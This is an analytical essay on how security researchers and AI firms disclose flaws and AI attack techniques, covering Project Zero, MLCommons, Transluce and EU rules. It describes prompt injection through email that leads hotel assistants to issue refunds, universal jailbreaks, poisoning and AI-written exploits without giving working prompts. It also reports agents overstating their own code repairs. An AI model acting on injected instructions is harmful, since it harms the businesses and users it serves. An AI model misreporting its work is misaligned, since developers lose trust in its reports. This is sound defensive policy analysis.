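In spring 2026 the British government had a similar dispute over source code. NHS England, which runs the health service there, had published code so that others could inspect and reuse it. On 29 April it issued an internal note telling staff to make all their code repositories private by default from 11 May. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* reports that it would allow public access only in exceptional cases. The note's reasons included AI models capable of "large-scale code ingestion, inference, and reasoning", as quoted in Neowin's *Is this the end?*

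According to Kimmich and John, NHS England decided to close repositories after reports of flaws found through Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic lets selected organisations use its Claude Mythos Preview model for defence. Estimates of how many it closed range from nearly 200 to over 850. A spokesperson told The Register (*NHS to close-source GitHub repos over AI, security concerns*) that the restriction was temporary while the organisation assessed the effect of AI and strengthened its security.

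Terence Eden, former head of open technology at the NHS's digital unit, called this an overreaction. In *NHS goes to war against open source*, Eden (2026) argues that most of the repositories contain material such as guidance and data sets, which couldn't realistically lead to a security incident. Other people had already copied the code, and he helped make sure all of it was backed up. Attackers can also use AI to probe a website without seeing its source code.

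Eden adds that the NHS published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app, which ran on millions of phones, without causing any security incidents. That is encouraging, but it is one heavily inspected app, released before today's AI agents existed.

On 14 May the Government Digital Service, which sets standards for government websites and software, published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. The guidance doesn't mention the NHS, but it rejects the NHS's approach. It accepts that reading source code gives attackers an advantage, which AI may increase, but calls that advantage "usually incremental" compared with whether the software has a weakness and how quickly its owner can repair it. It therefore says departments should keep code open by default. A department that wants an exception should write down who the attacker is, what publication would add and how harm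 could realistically follow, then review the decision periodically.

This test is sensible because it makes a department estimate what an attacker would gain from publication. But the guidance offers no measurements to support the word "incremental", and the gain may vary a lot between a booking system and a page of clinical advice. Closing a repository can't protect code that attackers have already copied, but it could make flaws in new code harder to find, or give a team a few more weeks to repair a flaw nobody else has noticed.

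Kimmich and John, whose brief includes recommendations from the open-source organisation OpenUK, doubt that closing source code would help for long. Freely downloadable models soon match the restricted model that prompted the closure, and the weaknesses remain until somebody repairs them. Closing code for a month could make sense if the team spends that month on repairs, but not if it only makes the team feel safer.

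### Does a catalogue entry count as a hint?

Madhavapeddy's agent had a particular library to search and a rough idea of what was wrong with it. An attack catalogue usually doesn't identify a target, and it describes flaws much more generally. An entry on path traversal would inform an agent that some software has this kind of flaw, but the agent's model almost certainly contains that information already. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, argues that leading models contain every documented class of software flaw. They probably also contain the older entries in ATLAS and OWASP's lists, which have been on the public web for years.

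A case study that names its target gives attackers much more of a hint. If it reports that a particular hotel's assistant obeys instructions in emails and can issue refunds, attackers know which assistant to attack.

AI weakens one reason for thinking that general descriptions are harmless, which is that few attackers can use them. In the earlier Goldilocks zone example, publishing a description helped 30 of 100 would-be attackers, and another 50 couldn't use it. If AI agents enabled 40 of those 50 to use it, publication would help 70.

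But agents also help attackers discover techniques. If 60 of the 100 could now get the technique from an agent without the publication, and ten still couldn't use it, publication again helps only 30. It helps almost none of them if every model can already describe the technique. It could help many more if the technique is new, no model can describe it, and few people have heard of it.

Agents may also make it less useful for attackers to know which threats lack defences, because an agent could quickly try every technique in ATLAS that fits the target.

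This works better for some attacks than others. An agent learns from its failures if it can see them immediately, as it can when it tries to crash a program. Ptacek considers this one reason models are so good at writing exploits. An agent can also see within seconds whether a prompt injection against a public chatbot worked. Poisoning remains slow, because an agent can write a hundred poisoned files in a minute but may have to wait months to learn whether any of them worked. Heldt and colleagues tested attacks on ordinary software and cryptography, so their success rates don't apply to prompt injection or poisoning.

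The older studies of exploit code need to be read with similar care. Kenna and Cyentia's figures cover flaws published from 2017 to 2020, when ready-made code saved attackers a lot of skilled work. If an AI agent can now write the code from a description, withholding the code will delay attackers less than it used to, and whether to publish the description becomes the more important decision.

### Published research as training data

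Fussell makes a different argument against openness in his article for IBM. He says that whatever security researchers publish, including blog posts, code and recordings of talks, can become training data for language models, which help inexperienced people combine techniques that used to take years to learn. He expects experts to keep their newest work in private groups, and already sees speakers describing techniques at conferences without releasing all the code.

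This could make a publication harmful even if no criminal reads it, because a model could learn from it and help thousands of people who have never heard of the author. Safety rules in one company's model wouldn't prevent this, as Madhavapeddy found when he moved from Claude Fable to DeepSeek.

IBM's article doesn't measure how much any publication adds to what a model can do. A catalogue probably adds little, because each entry is usually a few paragraphs summarising work already published elsewhere, and models may also have learned from the original papers and code. Removing an old entry wouldn't make existing models forget it. The argument is stronger for a new technique with working code, especially if only the author has it.

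The same training also helps defenders, since a model that has learned about prompt injection can point it out to a programmer who hasn't. Fussell acknowledges that private sharing would make it harder for newcomers to learn, and that companies relying on public research for their detection rules would have to find partners willing to share with them. A large bank could probably join the right private group, but the two people running a small chatbot company might not know it exists.

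Heldt and colleagues published the anonymised scores from their research and the code that analyses them, but withheld the flawed software, exploits and repairs, which other researchers can ask to see. They wanted to protect software that nobody had yet fixed, and they worried that future models might learn the answers, making the test useless.

### When defenders run the same agents

Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser shows how much a well-equipped defender can gain. The company used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to search its own code, and one Firefox release in April 2026 fixed 271 flaws found this way. Willison reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws that month, up from about 20 to 30 a month during 2025. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

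Mozilla has skilled staff, early access to a restricted model and a way to send updates to its users, all of which many small projects lack. Mozilla's numbers also measure repairs rather than attacks prevented, and criminals might never have found or used most of the 271 flaws.

An agent's repair can also fail. In another experiment by Heldt and colleagues, one agent changed the code and another, which could read the changes, attacked it. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds, but this overstates its skill, because it also won whenever the repair broke the program, and the rounds were not independent. In separate tests, at least one other exploit still succeeded in 92 of 524 cases (about 18%) after the original exploit had stopped working.

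The agents also overestimated their own repairs. In the private environments, they claimed a complete repair in 12 runs with known scores, but nine of those runs scored below full marks. A developer who installs a patch because the agent reports success may stop looking at a flaw that is still there.

Defenders have an advantage when they give an agent a catalogue, because they can also give it information that an attacker would mostly have to discover from outside. The hotel's programmers can supply the assistant's source code, its permissions and the drawing of where strangers can enter text, then ask the agent to check every catalogue entry against them. They can also act on the results before they have a perfect repair. For instance, if the agent finds an email that gets past their filter, they can lower the €50 refund limit.

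## What should a list leave out, and who should see the rest?

Anyone who knows of an attack has to decide how much to disclose, when, and to whom. They can name a class of attack without publishing code, wait for a patch before giving details, or send the details only to companies that can act on them. Publishers have recently tried several combinations, with different results.

### An alert without details

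Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives a product's maker 90 days to release a fix. If the maker meets that deadline, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix is released, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise, the team usually publishes at the deadline.

On 29 July 2025 the team began a trial called Reporting Transparency. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now also publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days run out. It still keeps the technical details private. Google's Big Sleep project, which uses AI to find flaws, follows the same policy.

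Tim Willis, who announced the trial, wants to shorten what he calls the "upstream patch gap". Many products contain parts from other companies. When a supplier repairs a flaw, the companies that use its part still have to add the repair to their own products, and users remain exposed until they install the update. If those companies know early that somebody has reported a flaw, they can ask the supplier about it and plan an update. Willis also wants the public to see how long repairs take to reach people's devices.

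Phone makers took months to patch a flaw in an audio decoder made by Dolby. Many Android phones automatically decode incoming audio messages to transcribe them, so an attacker could exploit the flaw without the owner opening anything. Google Project Zero (2026) reported it to Dolby on 26 June 2025. A fix reached ChromeOS, Google's laptop system, on 18 September. Samsung was the first to patch an Android phone, 139 days after the report. Google patched its own Pixel phones 54 days later, when the technical details had been public for 82 days.

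The trial covered this report, so phone makers could have read in the summer of 2025 that Dolby's decoder had a flaw, but not how serious it was. Android's developers rated it moderate, Samsung rated it critical, and Dolby played down the danger in its own notice. Project Zero recommends that phones stop automatically decoding audio formats that people rarely send. This would have helped even without a patch, but a phone maker couldn't have worked it out from a list of names and dates.

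### Has the trial made repairs faster?

Google Project Zero publishes tables of the flaws it reports. On 3 November 2026 the table for that year listed 57 fixed flaws, with a median repair time of 42 days. The median for flaws reported between June and December 2025 was 75 days.

Most of this improvement is only apparent, because the 2026 table also has 44 open flaws whose deadlines have not passed, and a flaw that takes 80 days to repair isn't counted as fixed until those 80 days are over. The comparison below leaves out flaws reported in the last 90 days and counts overdue flaws as slower than any fixed one. The first row comes from Google Project Zero's FAQ (2019), updated when the trial began.

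| Period | Flaws | Fixed within 90 days | Median repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 85% | Not given |
| June to December 2025 | 38 | 63% | 76.5 days |
| January to early August 2026 | 46 | 80% | 70.5 days |

On this count the median hardly changed, and vendors met the deadline less often than before the trial. The trial probably didn't slow them down, because the mix of products also changed. Microsoft made seven of the 13 late repairs in the 2025 table, all of them less than two weeks late. The 2026 table has several flaws in FreeType, a small program for drawing letters, and its developers fixed each one within four days.

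The tables also contain little information about the gap that Willis wanted to close. They have a column for the first user's device known to have received the repair, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 flaws fixed in 2026. They list the Dolby flaw's repair time as 83 days, although no Android phone had the patch until day 139. Willis promised to share the trial's findings, but Project Zero doesn't seem to have published an evaluation.

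Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on vendors but thought that an alert with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also noted that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. A reader replied that about half of the flaws then on the list were in Google's own products. The November 2026 table partly supports both views. Apple accounts for 33 of the 44 open flaws, but five of the six that have passed their deadline are in Google's Android and Pixel products. This suggests that Google doesn't publish the list only to embarrass its rivals.

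### Does the alert help attackers?

Willis calls the policy "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Project Zero argues that all complex software contains flaws, so an attacker learns almost nothing from hearing that somebody has found one in Android's media software.

The 2026 evidence on hints weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. Madhavapeddy's AI agent had at least rough information about what was wrong, which an alert doesn't provide. In Heldt and colleagues' very small sample, even a hint about where in the code to look made no consistent difference to attacks.

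Project Zero's experience is less reassuring. One researcher found the Dolby flaw in under two days after about three weeks of preparation, and another found a flaw in a Pixel video driver in under a day after about four weeks. The team had looked at other audio decoders, with mixed results, before it tried Dolby's. An attacker who knew which decoder to study could have skipped some of that search.

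How much the alert narrows the search depends on the product. Spies are already known to look for flaws in how iPhones open images, although they may infer from 25 open reports about Apple's image decoders that the current version is unusually promising. An alert that names openh264, an open-source video program from Cisco, points attackers to code small enough for an AI agent to search cheaply and completely.

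For open-source programs, attackers can also learn from the alert which project to watch. Project Zero itself thinks a public fix to source code usually discloses the flaw, even if nobody labels it as a security fix. An attacker who knows that openh264's developers have until 6 January to fix a flaw can have an agent examine every change they make until then.

The claim therefore remains reasonable for large products that attackers study anyway, but doubtful for small open-source ones. Project Zero could test it by announcing a random half of its reports, then comparing how quickly the flaws in each half were fixed and how often other people found the same flaws. It reported about a hundred flaws in the first ten months of 2026, so it might detect a large effect within a year or two.

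Publishing the alert is easier to defend than publishing the details that follow it. Project Zero claims that releasing full details of a few unfixed flaws doesn't meaningfully help attackers, because anybody skilled enough to turn its reports into a reliable attack could usually build a similar one without them. Here Project Zero judges the danger by the most capable attackers, which Shevlane and Dafoe warn against. Its argument also depends on it being hard to turn a report into an exploit, which is less true now that AI agents can write exploits.

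### What MLCommons withholds

A benchmark can help attackers in a different way, by showing them which model to misuse and for what. For example, it might show that one model resists requests about fraud but complies with requests about weapons. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, dealt with this problem when it tested eight models against known jailbreaks.

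| Published | Available only to authorised reviewers |
|---|---|
| Each model's overall grade, and how much worse it behaves under attack | Each model's results for one type of harm or one type of attack |
| Results for each type of harm and attack, averaged over all eight models | The choice of attacks, the altered prompts and the code |
| Scoring rules, and how often the automatic judge makes mistakes | The judge's models, instructions and thresholds |

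The reviewers are meant to be auditors and trusted researchers, so that outsiders can check the results without the attacks being published. So far, one member organisation has reviewed the attack code. Keeping the prompts secret also helps keep the test valid, since a developer who knew them could train a model to refuse those prompts and little else.

MLCommons treats every publication as irreversible and judges it by the worst harm that could realistically follow. It considers how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be, whether the content has a lawful use, whether attackers lack information rather than materials, and how capable the likely attackers are. For weapons that could kill large numbers of people, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than averages across all the models.

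The MLCommons test is stricter than the simple model, which weighs average harm. If publication would prevent a hundred small frauds but might contribute to one catastrophe, it could be justified under the simple model but not under the MLCommons test. The stricter test suits attacks involving weapons, but it would achieve little for an attack that makes a chatbot swear, because even the worst case is mild.

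Averages also do more to deprive buyers of information than to protect attackers from scrutiny. A charity choosing a model for a helpline would want to know which of the eight handles talk of suicide worst, which the average doesn't show. MLCommons accepts that such details can be useful. Child-safety experts told it that each model's results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to such abuse, and it expects to publish them in future.

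It hasn't done so yet because it requires results this sensitive to have a margin of error. Its automatic judge still makes too many mistakes, and the test uses only 24 basic prompts for each type of harm, so one prompt more or less changes a score by about four percentage points. Attack catalogues could easily adopt the same requirement. A claim that a particular product lacks a defence can direct attackers to that product even if the claim is wrong, so the publisher should at least know how likely the claim is to be right.

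### Flaws that somebody can fix

Warning a developer early is most useful if the developer can act on it. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, makes this the main distinction in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026. It calls a flaw a security vulnerability if almost everybody agrees the flaw is undesirable, malicious people could soon do real harm with it, and a specific, practical fix exists. Transluce normally tells the developer about these flaws first and the public within 60 days, unless the two agree to wait longer.

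Transluce calls most other problems behavioural flaws, such as a model flattering or manipulating its users. For these, it decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix is likely within the waiting period or the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem, and whether secrecy would protect anyone. If a chatbot flatters people into bad decisions, criminals gain little from learning about it, but customers who learn about it may choose a different chatbot.

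The rule works less well for dangerous attacks that have no fix. Transluce lists universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any subject, as security vulnerabilities. But its own definition of a security vulnerability requires a fix, and developers may be able to block only the version of a jailbreak they have seen. Prompt injection raises the same problem.

Transluce makes an exception for the worst of these cases. It may withhold information that would mainly help malicious people, especially if it concerns downloadable models, whose makers can't fix the copies people already have.

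When a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, Project Zero does almost the opposite and publishes the technical details immediately, reasoning that a flaw the vendor won't treat as a security problem needs no secrecy. This policy would have helped people running Ray, the AI software whose developers regarded a missing permission check as a feature. But it could be reckless for a dangerous jailbreak that the developer would fix if anyone knew how.

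### Sharing with a trusted group

If full publication seems too risky, a publisher can give the details to a small group. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the six companies in the pilot: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies may use what they receive only for safety and security, for instance to improve a filter or plan a test.

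The Frontier Model Forum says in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members have exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, and that this has led to concrete improvements. It gives no figures or examples that an outsider could check. The full agreement isn't public, as a commenter complains in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so it is unclear what happens to a company that breaks the rules.

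The arrangement fits attacks that work on several companies' models, but it leaves out nearly everyone who builds on those models. If OpenAI learns of a new kind of planted instruction, it can retrain its model, and customers benefit without knowing why. But only the hotel in the earlier example can lower its own refund limit. The Forum plans to extend sharing to other frontier AI companies, but that wouldn't include the hotel or a two-person chatbot firm.

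The risk of a leak grows quickly as more companies join. If each member independently had a 1% chance of leaking a secret, a figure chosen only for illustration, a group of six would have about a 6% chance of a leak and a group of 100 about a 63% chance.

Microsoft has much more experience with such groups. Security companies in its Active Protections Program sign confidentiality agreements and get details of coming patches, usually two weeks early, so that their products can recognise attacks as soon as a patch is out. In July 2025 attackers broke into many organisations that ran SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on their own servers. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that Microsoft had told its partners about the flaw on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and that attacks began on 7 July.

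Microsoft released its first patch the next day, so the earliest attackers can't have learned of the flaw from it. A leak from a partner would explain the timing, but nobody has proved one. The details could also have leaked after a researcher demonstrated the flaw at a contest in May, or the attackers might have found it themselves. Microsoft linked the attacks to groups based in China. Cyber Security News quotes the Chinese foreign ministry rejecting such accusations as smears.

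According to Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, Microsoft responded to the attacks by withholding exploit code from partners in countries that make companies report flaws to the government, including China. Those partners now get a written description instead. This was a sensible compromise in 2025, but withholding the code protects much less if an AI agent can write it from the description.

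Project Zero avoids such groups and normally refuses to share its reports with other affected companies, because it has seen secrets leak, patches slow down and organisers apply inconsistent rules about whom to include. Anyone can read its alert, which gives little detail but at least lets a small developer know whom to ask. Microsoft's programme shares much more detail, but only with a few companies.

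### Telling the authorities

Since 11 September 2026 the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to tell the authorities when somebody is exploiting a flaw in one of their products. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, explains that each report goes to a national response team, the teams of other member states where the product is on sale, and ENISA itself.

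In October 2023, while the law was still a draft, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that it would give many government agencies access to a constantly updated store of flaws without patches. They said hackers would want to steal this information and governments might use it for spying. They asked legislators to require reports only after a remedy was available.

The final law kept the 24-hour deadline but reduced the danger somewhat. In exceptional circumstances the first national team can delay passing a report on, and ENISA then sees only part of it. As Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* points out, the duty also covers a flaw only if there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it maliciously. Each flaw in the store is therefore already known to at least one attacker. But a thief could still sell other criminals a flaw that only one gang had known about, so the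 experts' objection still partly holds.

The store may hold secret, exploitable flaws for a long time. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 45% of the IT service providers in an ENISA survey took more than three months to patch critical systems. Authorities publish a reported flaw only when a fix or another remedy exists and the manufacturer agrees, although the law separately requires manufacturers to warn affected users.

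There is little evidence yet of how well the duty works. The reporting website opened on the day the duty began. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) says that manufacturers must type each report into a form, and that choosing the wrong national team can invalidate it. European agencies reminded manufacturers of the duty on 5 November, after a new wave of incidents, according to WAM's *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems* (2026). ENISA doesn't seem to have published how many reports it has received, so outsiders can't tell how large the store is or whether the duty has sped up any repairs.

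A catalogue of AI attacks describes general techniques rather than flaws in particular products. If criminals use prompt injection to steal from one company's assistant, the assistant's manufacturer may have to report the flaw in that product, but nobody has to report prompt injection as a technique.

### Saying that something is missing

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

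A developer that redacts information must describe what kind it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose. It must keep the full text for five years but doesn't have to send it to anyone automatically. Trade secrecy is a broad excuse for redaction, because a company could use it to hide an embarrassing gap in its defences as well as a valuable method.

Attack catalogues would benefit from the rule about explaining redactions. An empty list of mitigations in ATLAS is already ambiguous, and it will become more so if the publisher starts withholding information for safety. A short note such as "working examples withheld, no complete defence known" would save a developer from wondering whether she has missed something.

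The note would give attackers a clue too. If a publisher marks only its most dangerous entries, an attacker can look for those marks, much as Powell's attacker can find a weak site by looking for extra protection. The publisher can avoid this by withholding working examples from every entry and explaining the policy once.

### Four sample entries

Suppose a catalogue's editor has four entries to write.

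- **Known and fixable:** assistants that let one hotel guest open another's booking, because nobody limited their access.
- **Known and unfixable:** planted instructions in incoming email.
- **New and fixable:** a fault in one company's chatbot that shows customers each other's conversations.
- **New and unfixable:** a new way to get many models, including downloadable ones, to ignore their safety rules.

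The table applies the policies to these entries. None of the publishers wrote its policy for a catalogue, so some of the answers are extrapolations.

| Entry | Project Zero | Transluce | MLCommons | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, fixable | Full details, once users have had 30 days to update | No restriction, since the policy covers new flaws | General class and scores, no prompts or code | Little reason for secrecy |
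| Known, unfixable | Full details if the vendor won't fix it | No restriction | General class and scores, no prompts or code | Members may exchange examples and filters |
| New, fixable | Vendor, product and dates within a week, details later | Developer first, public normally within 60 days | Not covered, since it tests only known attacks | Members may get details, the public gets nothing |
| New, unfixable | Alert within a week, details at 90 days or when the vendor refuses | Case by case, and perhaps no details | Not covered | Members get details, the public gets nothing |

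For the access problem, the editor should publish a description, the repair and a harmless way to test it. In the table for the simple model, publication roughly halved harm when most attackers knew of a threat and the defence was strong. She should leave out the names of hotels that haven't made the repair, because those names would help thieves far more than they would help other developers.

Planted instructions are so well known that hiding the general description would achieve nothing. The editor should say plainly that no complete defence exists and use most of the entry to explain how to limit the damage, for example by requiring a clerk to approve refunds. She can leave out instructions that currently work, because developers can write harmless ones for their own tests and a ready-made list would mostly help people who couldn't write their own.

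The chatbot fault shouldn't be in the catalogue yet. Only one company can repair it, and a reader who learns of it early can only stop using the product. The finder should tell that company privately and set a deadline of perhaps 60 days. If other companies have built the chatbot into their own products, an early public alert makes sense because they may be able to switch it off. The alert should include how serious the fault is. Once users have the repair, the editor can describe the general mistake that caused the fault.

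The new jailbreak is the hardest case because, in the model, publication more than doubled harm when few attackers knew of a threat and the defence was weak. The finder should give the details to the main developers, who can look for signs of the attack and train later models to resist it. But people who run downloadable models may never get those later versions, and they can't all be warned privately because nobody has a list of who they are.

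The editor can still warn the operators publicly without describing the method. She can name the affected models, say that their safety rules are unreliable and advise operators not to rely on those rules alone. She should not say what kind of prompt works or how the finder discovered it, since even a vague hint may be enough for an AI agent to work out the method. She should also review the decision regularly, perhaps every three months, and publish a fuller description if criminals start using the jailbreak or somebody else publishes it, because withholding the details would then mainly keep them from the operators.
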